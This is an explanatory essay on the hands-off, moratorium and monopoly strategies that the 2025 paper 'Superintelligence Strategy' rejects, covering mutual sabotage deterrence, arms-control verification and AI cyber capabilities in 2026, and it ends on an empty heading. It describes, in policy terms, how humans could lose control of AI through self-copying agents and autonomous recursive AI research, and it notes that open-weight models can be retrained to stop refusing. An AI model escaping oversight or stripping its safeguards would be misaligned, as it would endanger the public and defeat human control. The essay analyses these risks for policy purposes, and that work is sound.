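# The hands-off, moratorium and monopoly strategies rejected in "Superintelligence Strategy"

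## What the paper proposes and how it sorts the alternatives

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper on how states should handle the approach of superintelligence, which the authors define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They treat the subject as a matter of national security and draw much of their reasoning from nuclear strategy. Their main proposal is that great powers deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Before setting it out, they describe three strategies that others had proposed, which they call hands-off, moratorium and monopoly, and dismiss each in a single paragraph.

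When the paper came out in March 2025, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic AI risks, and advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied data for training AI models. He has since become Meta's chief AI officer and, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang* page, leads its Meta Superintelligence Labs division. He was still chief AI officer in October 2026, when Witman (2026) described how Meta had recruited him in *A 44-minute call and a memo*.

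"Superintelligence Strategy" is written mainly for people who make security policy. It has a short version for lay readers and a longer "expert version", which Hendrycks and colleagues submitted on 7 March 2025 and revised on 14 April. The expert version contains the detailed arguments, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommends it to policy professionals. In a March podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, Hendrycks said he had just spent time in Washington explaining the proposal to officials. The aim was to have a worked-out plan "lying around" when AI became urgent to them.

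Hendrycks also told Frazier that the paper was meant to displace the plan for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, the leading idea in Washington in 2024. Under that plan, the United States would extend its lead, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. By early 2025 the Chinese laboratories had come much closer, and Hendrycks thought nobody could still count on a large lead. Of the three rejected strategies, monopoly was therefore the one the authors most wanted officials to drop.

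### The three threats

The authors judge every strategy by how it copes with rival states, with terrorists and with loss of control over AI itself.

AI could upset both the economic and the military balance between rival states. If AI systems come to do most work, a country's economic weight will depend on how many of them it can run, much as it now depends on its workforce. "Superintelligence Strategy" also warns of "superweapons", technical advances that would let one state escape the nuclear deterrence that now restrains it. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a strategic monopoly, one state would have enough power to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed rivals. In *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, a post introducing the paper, Hendrycks (2025) concedes that this is "a high bar", since the state would probably have to undermine mutual assured destruction,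 the condition in which any nuclear attacker can expect a devastating nuclear reply. According to the interview, AI might help a state do this by making the oceans transparent enough to find submarines, tracking mobile missile launchers, or helping to design a missile defence that works.

Even a superintelligence might not be able to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal soon. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate that followed the paper, Delaney notes that states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable an arsenal by more exotic means would probably miss some of it. Dozens of surviving warheads would be enough for a terrible retaliation. The paper's case for deterrence can still hold despite much of this doubt, because it rests on what rivals fear. A government that thinks a strategic monopoly is merely possible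 may still be unwilling to wait and find out.

Terrorists are a different problem because threats do not reliably restrain them. AI with expert knowledge of virology could help a small group make a biological weapon, and AI with strong hacking skills could help it attack power grids and other critical infrastructure. Hendrycks sees room for the great powers to cooperate here. An AI that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen adds little to a superpower's strength and endangers all of them, so they share an interest in keeping it away from terrorists. How serious the threat is depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and supporters of the hands-off strategy dispute that it does.

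"Superintelligence Strategy" describes three ways people could lose control of AI. They might hand over one decision after another to AI because those who refuse fall behind. Someone might release, or fail to contain, an AI agent that copies itself and gathers resources. People could also lose control through an "intelligence recursion", which is fully autonomous AI research in which each generation of AIs designs the next. Recursive self-improvement is an older name for much the same idea.

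"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. If its owner ran 10,000 copies around the clock, a naive count would equate their labour to that of a million human researchers (10,000 × 100). For comparison, Hendrycks guessed in the interview that OpenAI then had about 200 researchers. Progress would not speed up in proportion to the labour, because experiments take computing power and time however many researchers are waiting for the results. The argument does not require a proportional speedup, since even a tenfold one would fit a decade of AI development into one year. Hendrycks also said that the three most cited researchers in AI, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all thought that humans might lose control of such a process.

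The recursion connects the first threat with the last because it is the most likely way for one state to turn a small lead into a strategic monopoly, and also the activity in which humans would find it hardest to follow what their machines were doing. A government that fears a rival might start one even if it thought the danger was high. In his review of the paper, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that companies have the same motive and that some people would welcome the loss of control.

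### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Suppose the United States begins a recursion and China knows about it. If the Americans lose control of the result, China is in danger along with everyone else. If they keep control, they may soon be able to disarm China or dictate to it. Both outcomes threaten China's survival, so it has reason to stop the project without first working out which is more likely. The same reasoning applies to the United States if China begins one. "Superintelligence Strategy" uses this reasoning to derive Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name chosen to recall mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

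The means of sabotage form a ladder that starts with espionage, through which a state learns how far the other side has got. Next comes covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that it yields a worse model. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks told Frazier that missile strikes would be "pretty needless", because disabling a power plant would do. The authors also deny that they are advocating attacks. As with nuclear weapons, the threat is supposed to make carrying it out unnecessary. Each side knows that the other can see its project and wreck it, so neither starts a recursion, and the result is a stalemate. Whether governments would believe such threats, or carry them out, is disputed.

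To maintain the stalemate, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them, perhaps with AI systems that inspect code and report only whether it complies with an agreement. A country that made its AI projects fully proof against foreign spies and saboteurs would weaken the arrangement, because its rivals could no longer be sure of stopping it by mild means. Hendrycks therefore puts security against terrorists and disloyal insiders ahead of security against superpowers, which would also be slow and expensive to achieve. He compares this openness to rivals with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed one another to make observation flights over their territory.

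As both Mowshowitz and Delaney observe, "Superintelligence Strategy" makes two claims. It predicts that great powers will sabotage a rival that gets close to superintelligence, and it recommends that governments strengthen this dynamic because it is the safest path available. The two claims are sometimes hard to tell apart. Hendrycks writes in the introductory post that the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic, but in the interview he spoke of where the world might be later and said that the idea was probably not yet on China's radar. A LessWrong moderator who featured the post liked the paper's candour but complained that it kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable.

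The distinction matters for the rejected strategies, because the two claims do different jobs. The case against a monopoly leans on the prediction. If rivals would not in fact intervene, a Manhattan Project might still be reckless, but it would not fail for the reason that the authors give. The case against a moratorium depends more on the comparison with MAIM, and so on the recommendation: the authors think that states will not keep a promise to stop unless force stands behind it. (If force does stand behind it, MAIM may itself amount to an enforced halt.)

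Deterrence is the first of three parts of what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls its multipolar strategy. The second, nonproliferation, is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. States would track advanced AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs, guard the numerical parameters of the most capable models against theft, and have developers build in safeguards against misuse. Hendrycks argues that great powers would accept this out of self-interest, just as the United States is better off if Russia keeps track of its nuclear material. The third part, competitiveness, covers the military and economic use of AI, including drones, laws for AI agents and policies to soften the effects of automation. It also covers building chip factories outside Taiwan, because China could cut off the supply of chips from the island by an invasion or a blockade. Hendrycks, citing forecasters,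 put the chance of an invasion within the decade at 20 percent or more.

### The rejected strategies and the table of control levels

The hands-off strategy, which "Superintelligence Strategy" also calls "YOLO" (you only live once), would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Under the moratorium strategy, states would voluntarily halt AI development, either immediately or when tests detect certain hazardous capabilities. The monopoly strategy would concentrate development in one national or international project that seeks sole control of advanced AI. Its best-known form is the proposed American "Manhattan Project" for AI.

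A table later in the paper sorts policy options into low, medium and high control. "No restrictions" counts as low, while "Pause AI" and an AI Manhattan Project both count as high. Hendrycks and colleagues place their own proposals in the medium column and write, "We consistently recommend the medium control option."

This makes their choice look moderate, but it gives no reason to think the choice correct. An author can put almost any proposal in the middle by picking one laxer and one stricter alternative. The placement also depends on what the table measures. A pause and a Manhattan Project share a column, although the first would stop the development of superintelligence and the second would speed it up. If the table had ranked the options by speed, the Manhattan Project would have been near the hands-off strategy at the fast end, and a moratorium would have been at the slow end. MAIM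 might still have been somewhere between them.

The multipolar strategy would not fall in the middle if the strategies were ranked by how much force states threaten to use against each other. Neither the hands-off strategy nor a voluntary moratorium involves any such threat, whereas the multipolar strategy depends on a standing threat to disable, and in the last resort to bomb, the data centres of another nuclear power. Only an attempt at a strategic monopoly would plausibly rank higher. A reader who worries most about war between great powers could therefore call the paper's proposal one of the two extreme options, and the table does not explain why the strategies should be ranked by degree of control instead. Delaney makes the related point that nobody can fully assess the claim that MAIM is the safest path without considering the other strategies too.

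The categories also overlap more than the table's columns suggest. Hendrycks told Frazier that states would try to stop any one state from building superintelligence unless the terms were more agreeable, with clear sharing of the benefits or a more multilateral approach. He said this would come much later. If a joint project of that kind were the only one, it would be hard to distinguish from the international form of the monopoly strategy, which the table's logic would place under high control.

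## The hands-off strategy: no limits on developers, chips or models

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute four positions to supporters of the hands-off strategy. First, the government should not require AI companies to test their models, even for the ability to help make weapons, because that would slow American companies and let China win. Second, the government should not restrict exports of AI chips, because export controls concentrate power. Third, companies should keep releasing advanced models with open weights, so that anyone can download a model's numerical parameters and run or alter it. Fourth, little harm will follow, because AI helps defenders more than attackers.

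Hendrycks and colleagues write that, from the standpoint of national security, the hands-off approach is "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy". They give no argument there. Their reasons for calling it not credible appear elsewhere in "Superintelligence Strategy", but their reasons for calling it incoherent are harder to infer.

### Whether AI favours attackers

The other positions depend heavily on the fourth, that AI favours defenders. If it does, a government loses little by leaving models untested and letting anyone have them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the balance between attack and defence differs from field to field, and is least favourable to defenders in the two fields where terrorists could do the most damage.

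In biology, an attacker would have an advantage over a defender with equally good AI. An engineered pathogen could spread faster than anyone could develop, test and manufacture a cure, even if AI shortened the design work. Covid-19 reached most countries within about three months, while the first vaccines took most of a year.

The other is critical infrastructure. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but the operator of a power grid or water plant may leave the same flaw open for years. The equipment may have to run without a break, or the firm that wrote the software may have closed. AI that finds flaws quickly therefore helps attackers far more than it helps operators who cannot fix them.

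Open weights make both problems harder to correct. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. These safeguards are imperfect, but someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to stop refusing altogether, and the developer cannot see how it is used or withdraw it.

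Hendrycks and colleagues cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example of what a small group can do. The cult released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. One reader of the paper drew the opposite conclusion because the cult had spent a great deal of time making the gas and killed about as many people as a lone gunman might. The reader argued that even with ten times the deaths, nerve gas would compare poorly with bombs.

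This objection is fair for chemical weapons but weaker for pathogens, which multiply after their release. Aum Shinrikyo also sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and harmed nobody, partly because it used a strain meant for vaccines. The failure confirms that biological attacks are hard, but a competent adviser would have caught that mistake, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will supply competent advice.

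### Beating China while supplying it

The charge of incoherence is probably about China, although Hendrycks and colleagues do not spell it out. The strategy's supporters think the race with China is too important for American companies to be slowed even by required testing. Yet they would sell China the chips to train rival models and publish American models for it to use. If leadership in AI decides which country is stronger, a short delay for testing would do far less harm than giving a rival the hardware and the finished models. If leadership matters little, neither the chip sales nor the delay would do great harm.

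Supporters can escape this dilemma if "winning" means that the world runs on American technology. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, made roughly this argument in Taipei in May 2025, when he called the export controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument is a serious one because a China that depends on American chips may be easier to influence than one that makes its own.

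The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues similarly about models. In *Ben Horowitz* (2026), which introduces its co-founder's case for open-source AI, the firm calls it "a delusion" to think American laboratories could have kept secrets from China, since they employ so many Chinese nationals. It says the Biden administration's policy kept American models closed, which let the Chinese company DeepSeek supply the open models that American companies and universities now use, along with the political values built into them.

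This version of the strategy is coherent as a plan for market share and cultural influence, but it does much less for security as Hendrycks and colleagues understand it. The Chinese military could use an American chip just as well as a Chinese one, and a terrorist could download an American model as easily as a university could.

### Who holds the four positions

"Superintelligence Strategy" names nobody who holds all four positions. In his review, Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's rejection of the hands-off strategy and describes the strategy as popular among people "who are loud on Twitter", but he names no one either.

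Marc Andreessen, the other founder of Andreessen Horowitz, comes close to the hands-off strategy. He wants big companies to build AI aggressively and open-source AI to remain "completely unrestricted", according to Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of his 2023 essay of the same name. He argues that because AI is mathematics and code, governments could not contain it as they do plutonium without becoming totalitarian. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quotes his warning that big companies may use false claims about risk to obtain a government-protected cartel.

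Andreessen treats criminal misuse of AI as a real risk and wants governments and companies to use AI against it, in areas including cyber security and biological defence, rather than simply trusting that defenders will come out ahead. He gives the aim regarding China as "We win, they lose," and his essay's closing proposals do not cover chip exports.

David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, is a less clear example of the hands-off strategy. That July he defended selling China the H20, a reduced-performance Nvidia chip, arguing that a ban would give the market to the Chinese company Huawei. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month under his name and others', encourages open models, but it also calls for tighter enforcement of chip export controls and for government evaluation of the most advanced models for national security risks.

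The hands-off strategy therefore looks like a composite of positions that each have influential supporters, but Andreessen, Huang and Sacks do not clearly share all of them. Dismissing the whole strategy does not necessarily answer people who support only part of it. Someone could coherently, if perhaps recklessly, oppose required testing and still favour chip controls, on the theory that America should speed itself up and slow China down.

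### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

A stronger challenge comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who do not want a hands-off policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to reject nonproliferation, the second part of the proposal in "Superintelligence Strategy", and concentrate on resilience, the capacity to limit the harm when something goes wrong.

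Supporters of the hands-off strategy argue first that restrictions will not hold. The methods for building capable models are widely known, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. To keep such models scarce, a government would have to impose harsher measures every few years. Supporters also think that scarcity creates dangers. If most applications rely on a handful of models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. A country that has relied on secrecy is also very vulnerable once somebody leaks the weights.

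Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safeguards inside a model can prevent most misuse. A fraudster's request for a persuasive email looks the same as a marketing department's, because the criminal plan exists only in the fraudster's own software, which combines many innocent-looking steps. An email filter or a browser warning has a better chance of stopping the attack. The equivalent for biological weapons is to control dangerous materials and equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. A model that refuses to look for software flaws also can't help the people who need to find and fix them.

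Narayanan and Kapoor still support some regulation of developers, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They recommend open models only "cautiously", because wide release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, also sees resilience as a source of national advantage, and puts more weight on how a country deploys AI than on how developers build it.

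In a reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the two may be nearly right about jobs in 2035 but argues that AI could still change human life more than any earlier technology. That does little to rebut their argument about policy. The journalist Derek Thompson challenges it more directly. He accepts that the economic effects have been slow, but points out that AI models develop new abilities, including dangerous ones, that their developers didn't foresee. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

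Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), but conceded that attackers don't need years to reorganise around a new technology, as companies do. Slow adoption therefore gives no protection against misuse, and their case depends on whether defenders benefit more from AI than attackers do and whether governments pay for resilience. They call the American record on paying for resilience "underwhelming".

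They also estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so nonproliferation can gain only a few months. They conclude that governments should put their effort into resilience. But resilience takes time to build, and a few months' warning could help defenders a good deal if they use it.

### The cyber evidence from 2026

Project Glasswing gave defenders such a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such efforts "important but insufficient", since schools, hospitals and power grids need help too. Glasswing supports the claim that AI is useful for defence, but the defenders had a head start only because Anthropic restricted access. If it had published the weights, attackers would have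 had the same tool on the same day. A hands-off government would have allowed Anthropic to restrict access, but could not have required the next company to do the same.

Defenders had another success in October. Researchers who had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, reported two critical flaws, and its developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, but five days later SC Media UK reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers. However, much of the infrastructure that worries Hendrycks and colleagues cannot be fixed as quickly as websites can.

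Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that in September Dave Chismon, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. Software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true on 3 November, when Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

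Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software designed for authorised security tests, together with "cheap, capable open models" or illicitly resold access to other models. This supports the worry about open weights, although the resellers show that closed models are not secure either. The NCSC also found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, that their tools were easy to detect for now, and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

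Those findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the remedies lie with the organisations under attack. But many organisations have long neglected them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says that "tech on the cheap" has left old weaknesses for AI to discover, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Whether AI favours defenders therefore depends a good deal on who they are. A well-run software company may gain more from AI than its attackers do, while a hospital with ten-year-old equipment probably does not.

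A more worrying result came on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the institute had not planted a flaw for the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes another test, which used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges, against 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the top category, "Elite".

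The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), included advice to fix flaws within hours, which is a very large change for operators who now take years. If open models really are only months behind, criminals could have comparable tools without safeguards sometime in 2027.

Given this evidence, the claim that AI favours defenders is too confident as a general rule. Attackers may still lose their advantage in cyber security, because defenders are also finding and fixing flaws much faster. The evidence does not bear directly on biology, where the paper's argument is stronger because nobody can distribute a cure within hours.

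### How far US policy is from hands-off

The United States rejects the hands-off position on chips. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still use such chips by renting time in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls "a modest intervention" of a kind that countries make routinely, but they doubt that the controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, who can use open models.

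Washington has been much slower to regulate developers and models, even though several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in the autumn. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, compared in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

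The executive branch can also pressure developers without a new law. Kapoor and Narayanan cite its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which they consider a worrying example of government control over AI companies.

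## The moratorium strategy: an agreed halt to development

Under the moratorium strategy, the major powers would all pause AI development once a test found that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "more an aspiration than a viable plan." They argue that militaries want exactly the capabilities that count as dangerous, so no government can expect its rivals to hold back. A treaty would not change this, because without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own work. Without a threat of force, states will break their promises and some will start an intelligence recursion.

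This argument is against halting development, but many people who worry about the speed of AI want something milder. A pause stops development now, for a set time or until developers meet some condition. A conditional halt lets development continue until a test or an accident triggers a stop. A slowdown limits the pace of development without stopping it. The moratorium described in "Superintelligence Strategy" covers pauses and conditional halts, but the proposals that gained the most support in 2026 were for slowdowns.

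### Dangerous capabilities and the militaries that want them

Under a conditional halt, the dangerous model already exists when the test finds the danger, a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a halt because it thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train next, which takes more intrusive checks. If the model can do AI research, it may also find ways to train powerful models on less hardware, which would weaken any limit on hardware. The draft treaty would therefore stop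 development well before anyone trains a dangerous model.

In 2026 the US government acted on dangerous capabilities in AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These measures restricted who could use the models, but the companies kept developing new ones, and by the autumn OpenAI had a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

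Hendrycks and colleagues would probably have predicted this for hacking, which is useful to any military. Their claim is weaker for other dangers. No military wants an AI that it can't control, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that great powers will cooperate to keep biological weapons from terrorists. A recursion is the hard case because it offers a military advantage but risks a loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk in the double-digit percentages.

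Restraint is still possible despite military demand. MAIM also requires states to give up something they badly want. Restraint depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing and respond in time.

### Two arms treaties from 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a model for maintaining MAIM, is a useful test of whether states ever forgo weapons they want. Both superpowers were building systems to shoot down incoming missiles. The treaty limited each to two sites, and later to one, with no more than a hundred interceptors per site, too few to stop a full nuclear attack. Each government accepted the limit partly because its rival could have answered a better defence by building more missiles.

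The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was easier to keep than a ban on a decisive weapon would have been, because missile defences were expensive and did not work well. The United States shut down the one missile-defence site it was allowed within months of completing it. It withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and American officials were more worried about missiles from smaller states.

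Even so, the treaty lasted thirty years, sustained mostly by satellite surveillance and each side's ability to respond in kind rather than by a threat to attack violators. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union went on to run a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The two cases support the claim in "Superintelligence Strategy" that a treaty needs verification, but give less support to its claim that a treaty needs a threat of force.

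AI may be harder to limit by agreement than missile defences because governments would have less time to respond to cheating. Missile defences take years to build, so a government that catches its rival cheating has time to build weapons of its own. A recursion would move much faster. A government that discovered one halfway through and restarted its own project could be too late, so it would need a faster way to stop its rival.

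### Whether states could verify a halt

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Akash Wasil and colleagues, "Verification methods for international AI agreements", to support their claim that verification mechanisms are absent. The survey describes ten methods, including satellite imagery, energy monitoring, inspections of data centres and chips that report their own location, and how a state might evade each. It supports the claim only if "absence" means that no government has yet put the methods in place. That was true in 2025, but governments had not put in place the verification that would help MAIM work either.

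To make MAIM more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and "joint off-switches" with which several states could shut down a project together. They cite Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, who are more hopeful about verification than Hendrycks and colleagues' dismissal of a moratorium would suggest. Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections can often take their place. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that MAIM needs verification less than a treaty does, since a state that doubts what inspectors tell it can fall back on spies and sabotage. But MAIM has this advantage only over a moratorium that nobody enforces.

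A deeper difficulty is that inspectors may learn too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this problem in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), which "Superintelligence Strategy" also cites. Each side needs to see enough of the other's weapons programme to be confident that it is complying, but the same access may reveal how the weapons work or how to destroy them. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would rather save the cost of arming. In the 1990s, for example, American intelligence used equipment that UN weapons inspectors had installed in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

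An inspector at an AI company might learn valuable training methods or how to sabotage the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this by using AIs as inspectors and having them report only a verdict, an idea they call speculative. If it works, it would help a halt at least as much as it would help MAIM. It might be less necessary for a halt, because inspectors could learn a good deal from the number and location of the chips, whereas ruling out a recursion would require knowing what a company's most secret research project was doing.

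*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of verification that states could combine so that if one fails, another can compensate. Some are security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others depend on people, including whistleblowers. Much of the hardware still had to be built and tested when the study came out.

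The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would begin with cruder methods. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover some new models that needed no more computation to train than models already in use. People could keep using the existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 10^15 operations a second each, a roughly realistic rate, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the prohibited level.

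A fixed cap becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years, and a developer could then train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, and would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. This ban is probably the hardest part to verify, because a few people with a good idea are easier to hide than a data centre.

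### How MAIM resembles an enforced halt

Hendrycks and colleagues reject only a voluntary moratorium, but prominent supporters of a halt have long wanted an enforced one. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on training the most powerful models. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The later MIRI draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and would let states go further to disrupt a project if those failed.

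MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) begins with Yudkowsky's proposal and treats MAIM as another way of using threats to prevent dangerous AI development. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the "red line" that a rival must not cross. It must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, other states must be able to see when someone crosses it, and everyone must know where it is. The other four concern the credibility and size of the threat and whether the threatened government weighs what it would gain and lose.

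Hendrycks has suggested an intelligence recursion as a red line. MIRI objects that this line leaves very little time to react and that companies could approach it in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. MIRI also considers the paper's plan for transparency circular. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, and the threat is hard to make credible without that knowledge. MIRI recommends an earlier red line, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would be easier to monitor but would also delay some of AI's benefits. With such a line, MAIM would be close to a halt to development.

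*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four possible responses to advanced AI. It rates each for the risks of loss of control, misuse, war and "lock-in", meaning a bad state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
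| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of people who favour a halt. They are also somewhat generous, because they apply to a halt that governments have managed to agree on and enforce. A halt that broke down amid accusations of cheating could be as dangerous as mutual sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* does list difficulty of implementation among the drawbacks of a halt. It also says that if states under MAIM monitored each other closely and limited their AI infrastructure, the result would be "similar to a global Off Switch", its name for the machinery needed to carry out a halt.

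The two plans could even end the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence but does not last for decades. In a calmer period, states might then conduct a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. The halt proposed in the MIRI draft might last for decades, but one of the draft's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions is a cautious development project under global monitoring.

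The best answer in "Superintelligence Strategy" is that MAIM can begin without a treaty, because the threat of sabotage could restrain governments that cannot agree on one. Companies could also go on training better models for ordinary uses such as medicine or software, which the MIRI cap would largely prevent. These are substantial advantages, especially for a government that doubts that AI will cause human extinction.

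MAIM's advantage of needing no treaty would probably shrink with time, since Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections and formal understandings against fortifying data centres. Ordinary AI development can continue under MAIM only if states can tell it apart from a recursion. This was already difficult in 2025 and has become more so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If commercial development gradually turns into a recursion, states that want to prevent the recursion will have to restrict commercial development too, and MAIM will lose much of its advantage over a halt.

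### Calls for a halt or a slowdown since 2025

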